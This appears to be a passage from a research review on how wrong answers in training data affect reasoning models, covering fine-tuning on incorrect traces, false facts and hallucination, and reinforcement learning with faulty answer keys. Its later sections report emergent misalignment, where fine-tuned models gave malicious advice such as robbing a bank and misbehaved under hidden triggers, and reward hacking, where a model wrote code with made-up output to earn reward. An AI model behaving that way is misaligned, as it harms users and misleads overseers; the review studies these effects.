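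The training runs would need repeating because scores can vary by chance. Suppose the average score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points (an invented figure). An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 points between two answer keys, at the usual 5% significance level, would then require about 16 runs with each key. Most comparisons between sources rely on one run per dataset.

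Finding suitable questions would be harder than running the training. Exercises that appear both in textbooks and online are likely to be well known, web users may have copied the textbook answers, and the model may have memorised them. All three sets of answers would then be unusually accurate and share many of their remaining errors. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing recent or obscure textbooks and paying people to solve the exercises without looking up the answers, though those people's answers would no longer be typical of the web.

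Training on a fourth answer key, with the experts' corrections, would show how much the model gains from more accurate answers. If this worked no better than training on the least accurate of the other three keys, the ranking of sources would matter little for that model and set of questions.

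## Fine-tuning on reasoning with wrong final answers

In a simpler version of the answer-key experiment, researchers sort one teacher's reasoning traces by whether the final answer matches the reference answer, then fine-tune the same student on each group. In mathematics, students trained only on traces with wrong final answers often improve almost as much as students trained only on traces with right ones. But in several comparisons between groups of the same size, students trained on correct traces do better, and wrong traces seem to help only when many of their steps are sound.

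### Correct and incorrect traces from the same teacher

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, drew 3,000 random problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a public set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B, with its "thinking" mode switched off, wrote 16 solutions to each. A rule-based verifier accepted 22,222 of the 48,000 solutions and rejected the other 25,778. The researchers then fine-tuned four student models on each group separately.

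| Student (average of five mathematics tests) | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

The average gap between training on correct and incorrect traces was about one point, while training on either group raised scores by 9 to 24 points. Gaps were similarly small on tests of science, coding and general knowledge, and some favoured the incorrect traces. The pattern also held with a different teacher, Google's Gemma 3 12B. With much longer traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 46.5 after training on correct traces and 44.4 after training on incorrect ones.

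However, the incorrect group is also 16% larger than the correct group. It leans towards harder problems too, since a problem that Qwen3-4B solves 15 times out of 16 contributes 15 correct traces and only one incorrect trace. Both differences could have helped the students trained on the incorrect group. Some traces in that group may also have been right but rejected because the reference answer was wrong or the verifier missed a match, which would make the two groups more alike.

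The student models even improved on the problems whose wrong answers they had been trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the training problems before fine-tuning, 36.4% after training on correct traces and 34.6% after training on incorrect ones. If it had mainly memorised answers, training on incorrect traces should have lowered its accuracy. One likely reason it didn't is that wrong solutions to the same problem often end in different numbers, so no single wrong answer is repeated often.

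### Human solutions and wrong model solutions

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) added a third group, solutions written by people. Their teacher model, Gemma 2 27B, generated 64 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution at random where both existed. Besides the mathematics datasets MATH and GSM8K, they used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and Countdown, a number puzzle that comes without human-written solutions.

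| Task and examples per group | Student | Human | Incorrect model | Correct model |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH (7,500 human, 6,076 incorrect, 5,809 correct) | Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| GSM8K (594 each) | Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| MBPP (354 each) | Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
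| | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown (7,131 each) | Gemma 2 2B | – | 16% | 36% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 21% | 38% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

Gemma and Llama improved more from training on incorrect model-written solutions than on human-written ones in all three tasks that have both. Qwen did so only on the Python tasks. It already solved 53% of the MATH test before training, and none of the three groups of solutions helped it much there.

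These scores are each student's highest test score from any evaluation, which makes small gaps unreliable. For Llama on MATH, training on incorrect solutions beats training on human ones by 23% to 19% when highest scores are compared, but human solutions lead by 17% to 15% on Chandra and colleagues' averages. The gaps on GSM8K are too large to dismiss for this reason, and all three groups there have 594 examples. But the teacher rarely failed on GSM8K, so the problems with an incorrect solution were probably harder than the random sample in the correct group.

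Much of the human solutions' disadvantage probably comes from how they are written. Chandra and colleagues had the teacher paraphrase the human MATH solutions without adding details. The paraphrases raised Gemma 2 2B from 17% to 20% and the larger Gemma 2 9B from 30% to 37%, above the 34% that the 9B model reached with the teacher's own correct solutions. They attribute this to students learning more easily from text that resembles what they would write themselves. A correct human solution, including one from a textbook, can therefore be poor training text until a model rewrites it.

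### Comparisons that correct traces win

Correct traces have the clearest advantage on Countdown, where a player must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. To make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, one correct trace uses 86 − 50 + 63 − 42, while an incorrect trace uses 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. With 7,131 examples in each group, training on correct traces did better by 16 to 20 percentage points. Finding the right combination is the whole task, so an incorrect trace lacks the most useful part. Training on correct traces also did better for all three students on the Python tasks, with equal numbers of examples, though by smaller margins.

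In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained large student models on solutions written by smaller teacher models. The teachers, which had been trained to reason using reinforcement learning, wrote one solution to each of the harder MATH training problems. The students then learned from either all the solutions, only the correct ones or only the incorrect ones.

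| Student and teacher (Qwen2.5 models) | Before training | All | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Math-7B, taught by 1.5B | 30.71 | 45.57 | 50.76 | 43.77 |
| 14B, taught by 7B | 35.91 | 50.02 | 53.18 | 50.28 |
| 32B, taught by 14B | 38.92 | 58.73 | 59.83 | 55.94 |

The paper's text gives an average score of 53.53 for the 14B student trained on correct traces, but the student's five test scores average 53.18. Students trained on correct traces outscore those trained on incorrect ones by 7.0, 2.9 and 3.9 points. Much of this difference comes from AMC, which has only 40 questions. Without AMC, the gaps shrink to 3.7, 1.8 and 1.1 points.

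The paper doesn't report how many traces each group had. The teachers scored 59%, 78% and 81% on a MATH test, so the correct groups were probably larger, perhaps several times larger for the two stronger teachers. Each problem had only one solution, so the correct groups also covered different, presumably easier problems. But size can't explain why all three students did better with the correct traces alone than with the full set, which contains the same correct traces plus the incorrect ones. In this experiment, adding the incorrect traces lowered the average.

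Earlier studies support this. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), Ho, Schmid and Yun found that hand-checked rationales worked better than the same number of unchecked ones. According to *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026), Lippmann and Yang (2025) found that fine-tuning on traces with wrong answers improved models, but less than fine-tuning on traces with correct answers.

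### What a filter removes

Discarding wrong traces doesn't always help, even if they are somewhat worse than correct ones, because filtering also makes the dataset smaller and easier.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, got higher scores when they kept traces with wrong final answers in the training data. They were teaching reasoning models to write shorter solutions, using 1,000 difficult problems and traces from the model they were training, apparently Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Only 421 of the traces had correct answers. The model trained on all 1,000 scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, which have 30 competition problems each, while the model trained on only the 421 correct traces scored 43.3% and 33.3%.

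They argue that a model fails mostly on hard problems, so removing its failures removes the long, exploratory solutions that hard problems need. They report that the spread of trace lengths was more than four times as wide in the full set, although the caption of the chart they cite describes the comparison set as DeepSeek traces. A filter would certainly remove hard problems here, but the evidence that this lowered the scores is weak. The gaps are two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts at each problem, what appears to be the same model scores 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT. The model also scored higher on AIME before either kind of training, at 73.3%.

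Training on a random 421 of the 1,000 traces would have shown how much of the loss came from dataset size alone. The paper's closest test used a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 with 500 examples and 52.5% with 1,000, so dataset size may have mattered little. The formula for the training examples raises another doubt because it places the correct answer after the reasoning. If Fan, Li and colleagues followed it for every trace, the student never copied the wrong final answers.

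*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the paper behind the OpenThoughts datasets, tests filters on a larger scale. Each experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples, usually with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and measured its average score on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science. The filters either used a language model to check the answers or kept answers that agreed with a majority. None of them improved the average score significantly.

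The number of examples stayed the same, so smaller datasets can't explain this result. The standard error of an average score was typically around 0.3 to 0.6 points, so a gain of about one point could have gone unnoticed. The filters also make mistakes. The result therefore shows only that the available filters helped little, not that wrong answers do no harm.

Choosing harder questions did help. The best question filters improved average scores over random selection by about 4% for mathematics data and 6% for programming data. One of these filters selected the questions that a model rated most difficult, and another selected those to which a model wrote the longest responses. This supports the lost-difficulty explanation. *Logics-STEM* also supports it, reporting that discarding mismatched responses lowered performance.

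Yu and colleagues found, however, that hard problems aren't always necessary. They selected problems that the student could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts (444 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base) and sampled enough solutions to match the size of their main dataset. Training on these easy problems worked nearly as well as training on the random 3,000. These students were base models, which still had to learn to write long solutions, and a model can learn that from easy problems. The model in *Hint Tuning* could already write them, so it may have had more to gain from hard problems.

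Wrong traces can also make up for a shortage of data. Fine-tuned on 512 correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on the five mathematics tests. Adding 2,560 wrong traces raised this to 26.4%. Because the second dataset is six times as large, the comparison shows only that adding wrong traces was better than adding none, not that they are as good as correct ones. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

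### Sound steps before a wrong ending

Yu and colleagues think that fine-tuning on long traces mainly teaches a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through to the end. They illustrate this with two traces for the product

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}.$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. The incorrect trace rewrites every factor as $(k+1)/k$, as the correct one does, but runs $k$ from 2 to 502 instead of from 1 to 501. It then cancels the terms correctly and gets 503/2.

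503/2 follows correctly from the wrong range. The student is therefore trained on a false step only where the range goes wrong, and on valid cancellation after that. If a trace has $T$ tokens and $w$ of them don't follow from the text before them, roughly $w/T$ of the training on that trace is on false steps. The traces in the main experiment averaged 1,337 tokens, so 20 false tokens (an invented number) would make up 1.5% of an average trace.

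Counting tokens may understate the harm, because standard training reacts more strongly to tokens that the student considers unlikely. If the student gives a token the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p)=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla(-p),$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction and size of the training adjustment. A surprising false step thus has more influence than a predictable one. Yu and colleagues also trained students with the loss $-p$, which lacks this extra factor. The average gap between correct and incorrect traces was then 0.8 points instead of 1.0, so the factor probably didn't matter much in their data.

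The final answer is also a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples, a student must take four of six courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses, which allows 9 possible programmes. One trace gets 9 by counting the same case three times. Another divides the problem into the right cases but miscounts two of them and gets 15. Filtering by final answer would keep the first trace and discard the second, even though the second uses a better method. In a sample of ten correct-answer traces from Gemma 2 27B, four had fundamentally flawed reasoning, while six of ten wrong-answer traces had only minor problems. These samples are tiny, but they help explain why sorting by answer sometimes makes so little difference.

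Yu, Wang and Wang tested the explanation more directly on GSM8K by adding two kinds of wrong-answer traces to a set of correct-answer ones. Adding traces with many valid steps raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points for all four students, while adding traces with few valid steps lowered it for all four. The paper doesn't give the dataset sizes, so some of the gain may come from having more examples, but that can't explain the loss.

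### Where wrong answers should do more harm

This explanation implies that wrong answers should be much more harmful when a trace contains little else of use. In a one-word answer to a factual question, the false share $w/T$ can be 100%. The student can then learn only a false fact, and the harm from false facts is a separate question from the effect of imperfect reasoning. Worked solutions also vary widely in length. TextbookReasoning's solutions average 410 tokens, less than a third the length of the traces in Yu and colleagues' main experiment, so an error of the same size would make up a larger share of the text.

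Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, reversed the usual experiment by keeping the final answers right and making the steps wrong. The tasks were questions about short passages or lists of facts, and each short trace gave the type of question and the relevant fact. On questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training with wrong steps, 52.9% with right steps and 60.3% with no steps. On questions from Bing users, the scores were 20.3% with wrong steps and 26.3% with right steps.

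The results vary too much by dataset to show that wrong steps help. But in five of the six combinations of student and dataset, training on answers alone worked about as well as training with correct steps, or better. The students apparently learned mostly from the final answer in these tasks, so a wrong answer would probably hurt more than it does in a long derivation, though Bhambri and colleagues didn't test that.

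Long traces should also do harm if they are wrong throughout. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write completely flawed solutions. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade need 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons need. The answer is 3, but the trace multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and gets 9.26. The researchers then trained Gemma 2 2B on mixtures of such traces and correct ones.

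| Share of completely flawed traces | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---:|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The paper describes the result at 25% as tolerance of moderate errors, because 18% is still slightly above the score for human solutions. But it is more than a fifth lower than the student's accuracy after training on entirely correct model traces. When trained only on flawed traces, the student did worse than the 12% it scored before training.

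The TextbookReasoning pipeline's instruction to add steps leading to a given answer could produce traces like these when the answer is wrong. Yu, Wang and Wang cite a finding by Lee and colleagues (2026) that asking a teacher model to justify a known answer can make its traces worse for training, even when the answer is right.

Filtering against a false reference answer, as in the cookie problem, would leave solutions that mostly repeat one mistake. These experiments didn't reproduce that effect. Their answer keys were presumably mostly right, so the incorrect groups contained whatever mistakes the teacher made.

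## Fine-tuning on false factual answers

Training a model on wrong final answers often does little harm in mathematics, where many of the steps before the answer are sound. Short factual answers have no such steps. Training on them can make a model less accurate even when they are correct, and training on deliberately false ones can change its behaviour far outside the subject.

### Correct answers to unfamiliar questions

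Researchers had long suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, and short questions with answers from the database Wikidata. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of examples. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions by how often the model was right.

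| Category | The model's answers before training | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
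| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

They fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the unknown facts would have made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the unknown facts had lowered its accuracy. A simple formula fits the results well:

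$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts learned so far, as shares of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half should cost about 4 points. With such a dataset, accuracy in fact fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

The model also forgot facts it had previously recalled reliably. Both training datasets contained correct answers, but after 50 passes through the one with only unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% after training on highly known facts.

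Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns to give answers that aren't based on what it knows. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, which supports this conclusion. When they replaced the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know", it declined to answer many test questions, but its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it.

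A follow-up by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in three open models from 2024. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 93% accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set, then fell to 78% as it learned unknown ones. The researchers don't explain this drop as the model learning to guess, because any unfamiliar fact should then do damage. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries, giving some places realistic names such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena) and others random codes. A million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million with codes lowered it by at most 4.

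New facts therefore seem to interfere with similar old ones. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may answer that Milan is there too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model when its answers drifted from those of an earlier version, and the model still learned the new facts.

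Under either explanation, a correct textbook answer can make a model less accurate if the model lacks the knowledge behind it. Specialised textbooks could be a difficult case because they contain many obscure facts about things with similar names, such as related drugs or enzymes. Answers the model writes itself should cause less of this harm, since they contain few facts new to it. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a model was less factual after training on responses written using retrieved documents than after training on responses written without them. The usual ranking of sources may be reversed for this harm.

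The size of the effect in a reasoning dataset is uncertain, because most of these experiments used answers of a few words and many passes through the data, whereas textbook solutions usually explain the answer. With 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses, the loss was 7.4 points, about half as large. In the 2024 study, overall accuracy was 43.6% after training on "maybe known" facts and 40.5% after training on "highly known" ones, so keeping only the easiest facts isn't the best remedy either.

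Reasoning models also guess when they don't know the answer. In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's traces, after which it declined under 1% of factual questions but got only 38% right. They instead trained the model to end its reasoning with "I don't know" on questions it had never answered correctly, then used reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only when $p-(1-p)>-0.5$, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so $p$ must be above 25%. A combined score for accuracy and honest refusals rose from 39.3% to 61.5%, and accuracy was 40.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 47.2% accuracy, however, so the BARREL model probably declined some questions it could have answered.

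### Better medical answers, worse explanations

A model can also get better at choosing answers while its explanations become less accurate. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on medical exam solutions written by a much larger DeepSeek model. Another model, Kimi K2.6, judged each of the fine-tuned model's reasoning steps on 1,273 test questions. A clinician also checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them.

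| Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy (majority of 64 answers) | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Wrong steps, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps, questions the student got right both times | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| Wrong steps, clinician's check | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

Other judges gave quite different absolute rates, so 50.3% isn't a reliable count of false statements. The increase is better established, because it appeared with every judge and remained when the judge couldn't see the correct answer. Larger students showed it too, though less strongly.

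Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to get the details right. It probably didn't just copy the teacher's mistakes, because the teacher made far fewer of them. Errors rose most in steps that proposed or weighed diagnoses, from 31% to 62%. Choosing an option required much less new knowledge. On 123 of the 159 questions where the student's majority answer changed from wrong to right, the correct option had already been its second most frequent answer.

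Filtering by final answer would keep many of these faulty explanations. But the problem doesn't affect every subject or student model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rate of wrong steps fell slightly. Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker in medicine, made fewer errors after training.

### Wrong advice and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and science. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions per field, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.

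Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it misbehave broadly, while training on the correct answers did not. After training on wrong car maintenance advice, for example, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Wang and colleagues think models learn to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they would give such advice. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better.

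They also mixed wrong answers with correct ones. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. Toxic-persona activity rose with only 5% bad data, before their tests detected any misbehaviour. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found noticeable effects in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of answers were wrong. Their statements about the effects of 10–25% wrong data contradict each other, so the paper is a poor guide to the effects of small shares.

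Wang and colleagues gave a model trained on insecure code 35 further training steps, with four correct examples in each, and its misbehaviour rate fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that good data can hide the problem instead of removing it. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o almost never misbehaved on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to format them as Python code. Some models still misbehaved on such prompts after further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation. Passing an ordinary test therefore doesn't prove that a small share of bad data was harmless.

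*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice led to misaligned responses about 45% of the time, and fine-tuning it on a random 5% of that advice had about the same effect. About 300 bad examples can therefore be enough to cause misalignment on their own. The smaller set contained no good advice, so the result doesn't show that a dataset with 5% bad answers is dangerous.

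Other researchers question how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it with little loss of performance on the task. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also found that models were most misaligned on prompts similar to their training data, which they see as evidence against a complete change of character.

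Models may misbehave at low rates without being trained on wrong answers. *Position* (2026) reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after training on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences. A rate of a few per cent after training on wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that their falsehood caused the misbehaviour. Rates are also difficult to compare between studies because the field has no standard way to measure different kinds of misbehaviour (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

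### Deliberate falsehoods and accidental errors

Many of these experiments used advice that could hurt somebody, so they can't separate the effect of false answers from that of harmful ones. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used harmless falsehoods about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports. They had a model write wrong answers and make them progressively worse, then sorted the results into five levels. In one problem, the correct answer is 90% of 120, or 108. A mildly wrong solution gives 110, while one of the worst uses wrong values for both numbers and gives 240.

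Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, separately on each level of error. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. In all four subjects, the lower the probability the model gave the false answers relative to the true ones, the more it misbehaved. After training, the model stated false answers in its own responses but still favoured the true ones in multiple-choice questions. The researchers think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

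Researchers fine-tuned a model on two sets of false answers about 12 news events. One set came from a model instructed to assert the false version of each event, and the other from a model given a detailed description of a world where that version was true. The second set caused less misbehaviour for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because the fine-tuned model could more easily adopt the falsehood as true.

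The GPT-4o results seem to conflict with this, since training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues scored as incoherent rather than misaligned.

The wrong answers in both studies were intentional and usually made up the entire training set, whereas errors in real reasoning datasets are accidental and scattered among correct answers. Earlier checks found error rates of about 5% for forum answers and 15% for filtered model answers. Both rates are below the 25% at which wrong health advice had a visible effect, but 25% isn't a safe limit because mixed data also had hidden effects.

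The origin of an error may also matter. A model's own mistakes are usually consistent with what it has already learned, so training on them should cause little misalignment, but the model may readily learn them as facts. An extraction program that attaches a textbook answer to the wrong question could produce an answer that strongly contradicts what the model has learned, much like the worst arithmetic answers. No experiment here compared these two kinds of error directly. A set of health answers from unreliable websites, with a quarter of them wrong and many of those harmful, would resemble the experimental data much more closely than a mathematics dataset with occasional errors would.

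## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) never gives the model a false answer to copy, so a wrong key can reinforce only mistakes the model already makes. In some experiments, models learn almost as well when 40% of the rewards are wrong, while in others wrong keys lower scores by about ten points. Much of this difference comes from the kind of error each experiment used.

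### How a wrong key changes an update

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. It turns the reward $r_i$ for each attempt, 1 for a match with the key and 0 otherwise, into an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group of attempts at the same question. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

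Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Five give the true answer, two give the same wrong answer and one gives something else. If the key contains the wrong answer that two attempts gave, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Final answer | Attempts | Advantage with the correct key | Advantage with the wrong key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True answer | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
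| Wrong answer that is in the key | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| Another wrong answer | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

When the key is wrong, training discourages the true answer just as much as an unrelated mistake. The formula also gives rare matches more weight. If a share $q$ of the attempts matches the key, each match has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, so a single match among sixteen attempts has an advantage of +3.87.

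If no attempt matches the wrong key, every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a key inactive noise. It calls a wrong key active noise if the model can produce that answer. In the cookie problem, the key of 2 would be active noise, and the mistyped 41 would almost always be inactive.

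A wrong answer key rewards an attempt only when the model reaches the same wrong answer, so how active the key is depends on how often that happens. If the model gives that answer in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing it. At 25%, the chance is about 90%. A key can also become active or inactive as training changes the model's answers.

### Random errors and fixed keys

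There is a simple theory for errors that strike at random. Let $\rho_+$ be the false positive rate, the share of incorrect attempts that earn a reward, and $\rho_-$ the false negative rate, the share of correct attempts that don't. A correct attempt then has an expected reward of $1-\rho_-$ and an incorrect one has an expected reward of $\rho_+$. The difference between them is

$$J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-.$$

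Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the reward that correct and incorrect attempts have in common, so $J$ measures how much of the learning signal is left. $J$ is 1 when there are no errors, and 0.7 when 10% of incorrect attempts earn a reward and 20% of correct ones don't.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the effect of $J$ in a simplified model of RLVR. When $J$ is positive, incorrect answers disappear. When it is zero, training favours neither correct nor incorrect answers, and when it is negative, incorrect answers become dominant. Random errors should therefore slow learning without changing its end point, as long as $J$ stays above zero. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at $J=0$. But because training budgets are limited, slower learning can still lead to a lower score. Gupta and Joshi report that the models in these experiments scored about 15 or 16 at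 $J=0.3$, compared with 20.8 without errors.

The theory assumes that the chance of a wrong reward depends only on whether the attempt is correct. A wrong key violates this assumption because it rejects every correct attempt and accepts one particular mistake, and does so every time the question recurs. In the example with eight attempts, the false negative rate is 100% and the false positive rate is two thirds, so $J$ for that question is −0.67. $J$ is 0 for an inactive wrong key.

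Averaging $J$ over the dataset hides this. If 20% of questions had keys like the one in the example and the rest had correct keys, the overall $J$ would be 0.67. The theory would predict somewhat slower learning, even though training would push the model towards a false answer on a fifth of the questions.

The other questions can make up for some of this, because all of them change the same model. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that in a batch of ordinary size, a question's own attempts accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from other questions. These can easily outweigh one wrong key, so wrong keys should matter most when many of them push the model in the same direction.

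Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct rewards in two ways. When they flipped about 20% of them at random, the average update still pointed in the same direction as the correct one. They then flipped the same share by a rule, taking rewards from the longest correct responses and giving them to the shortest incorrect ones. The cosine between the corrupted and correct updates, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions, fell to 0.29. With 31% of rewards flipped by the rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

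In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals while introducing errors into the verifier. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write code with made-up output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly. Egashira and colleagues also found that the error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome well.

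Isolated wrong keys are harder to exploit than a single phrase that earns reward on any question, because the model would have to learn a different false answer for each question. They are still more dangerous than random errors, because each wrong key repeatedly rewards the same mistake.

### The case for robustness

Two papers from 2025 did much to spread the idea that RLVR tolerates wrong rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had nothing to do with its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, its score on the MATH-500 test set rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also trained the model only on answers labelled as incorrect, and it came within 5% of the result with correct answers.

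In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. With 50% of rewards flipped, where $J$ is zero, the model didn't learn, as the theory predicts.

Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped Qwen. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update, called clipping, strengthens behaviors the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. A third explanation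 is that strong models improve under almost any reward.

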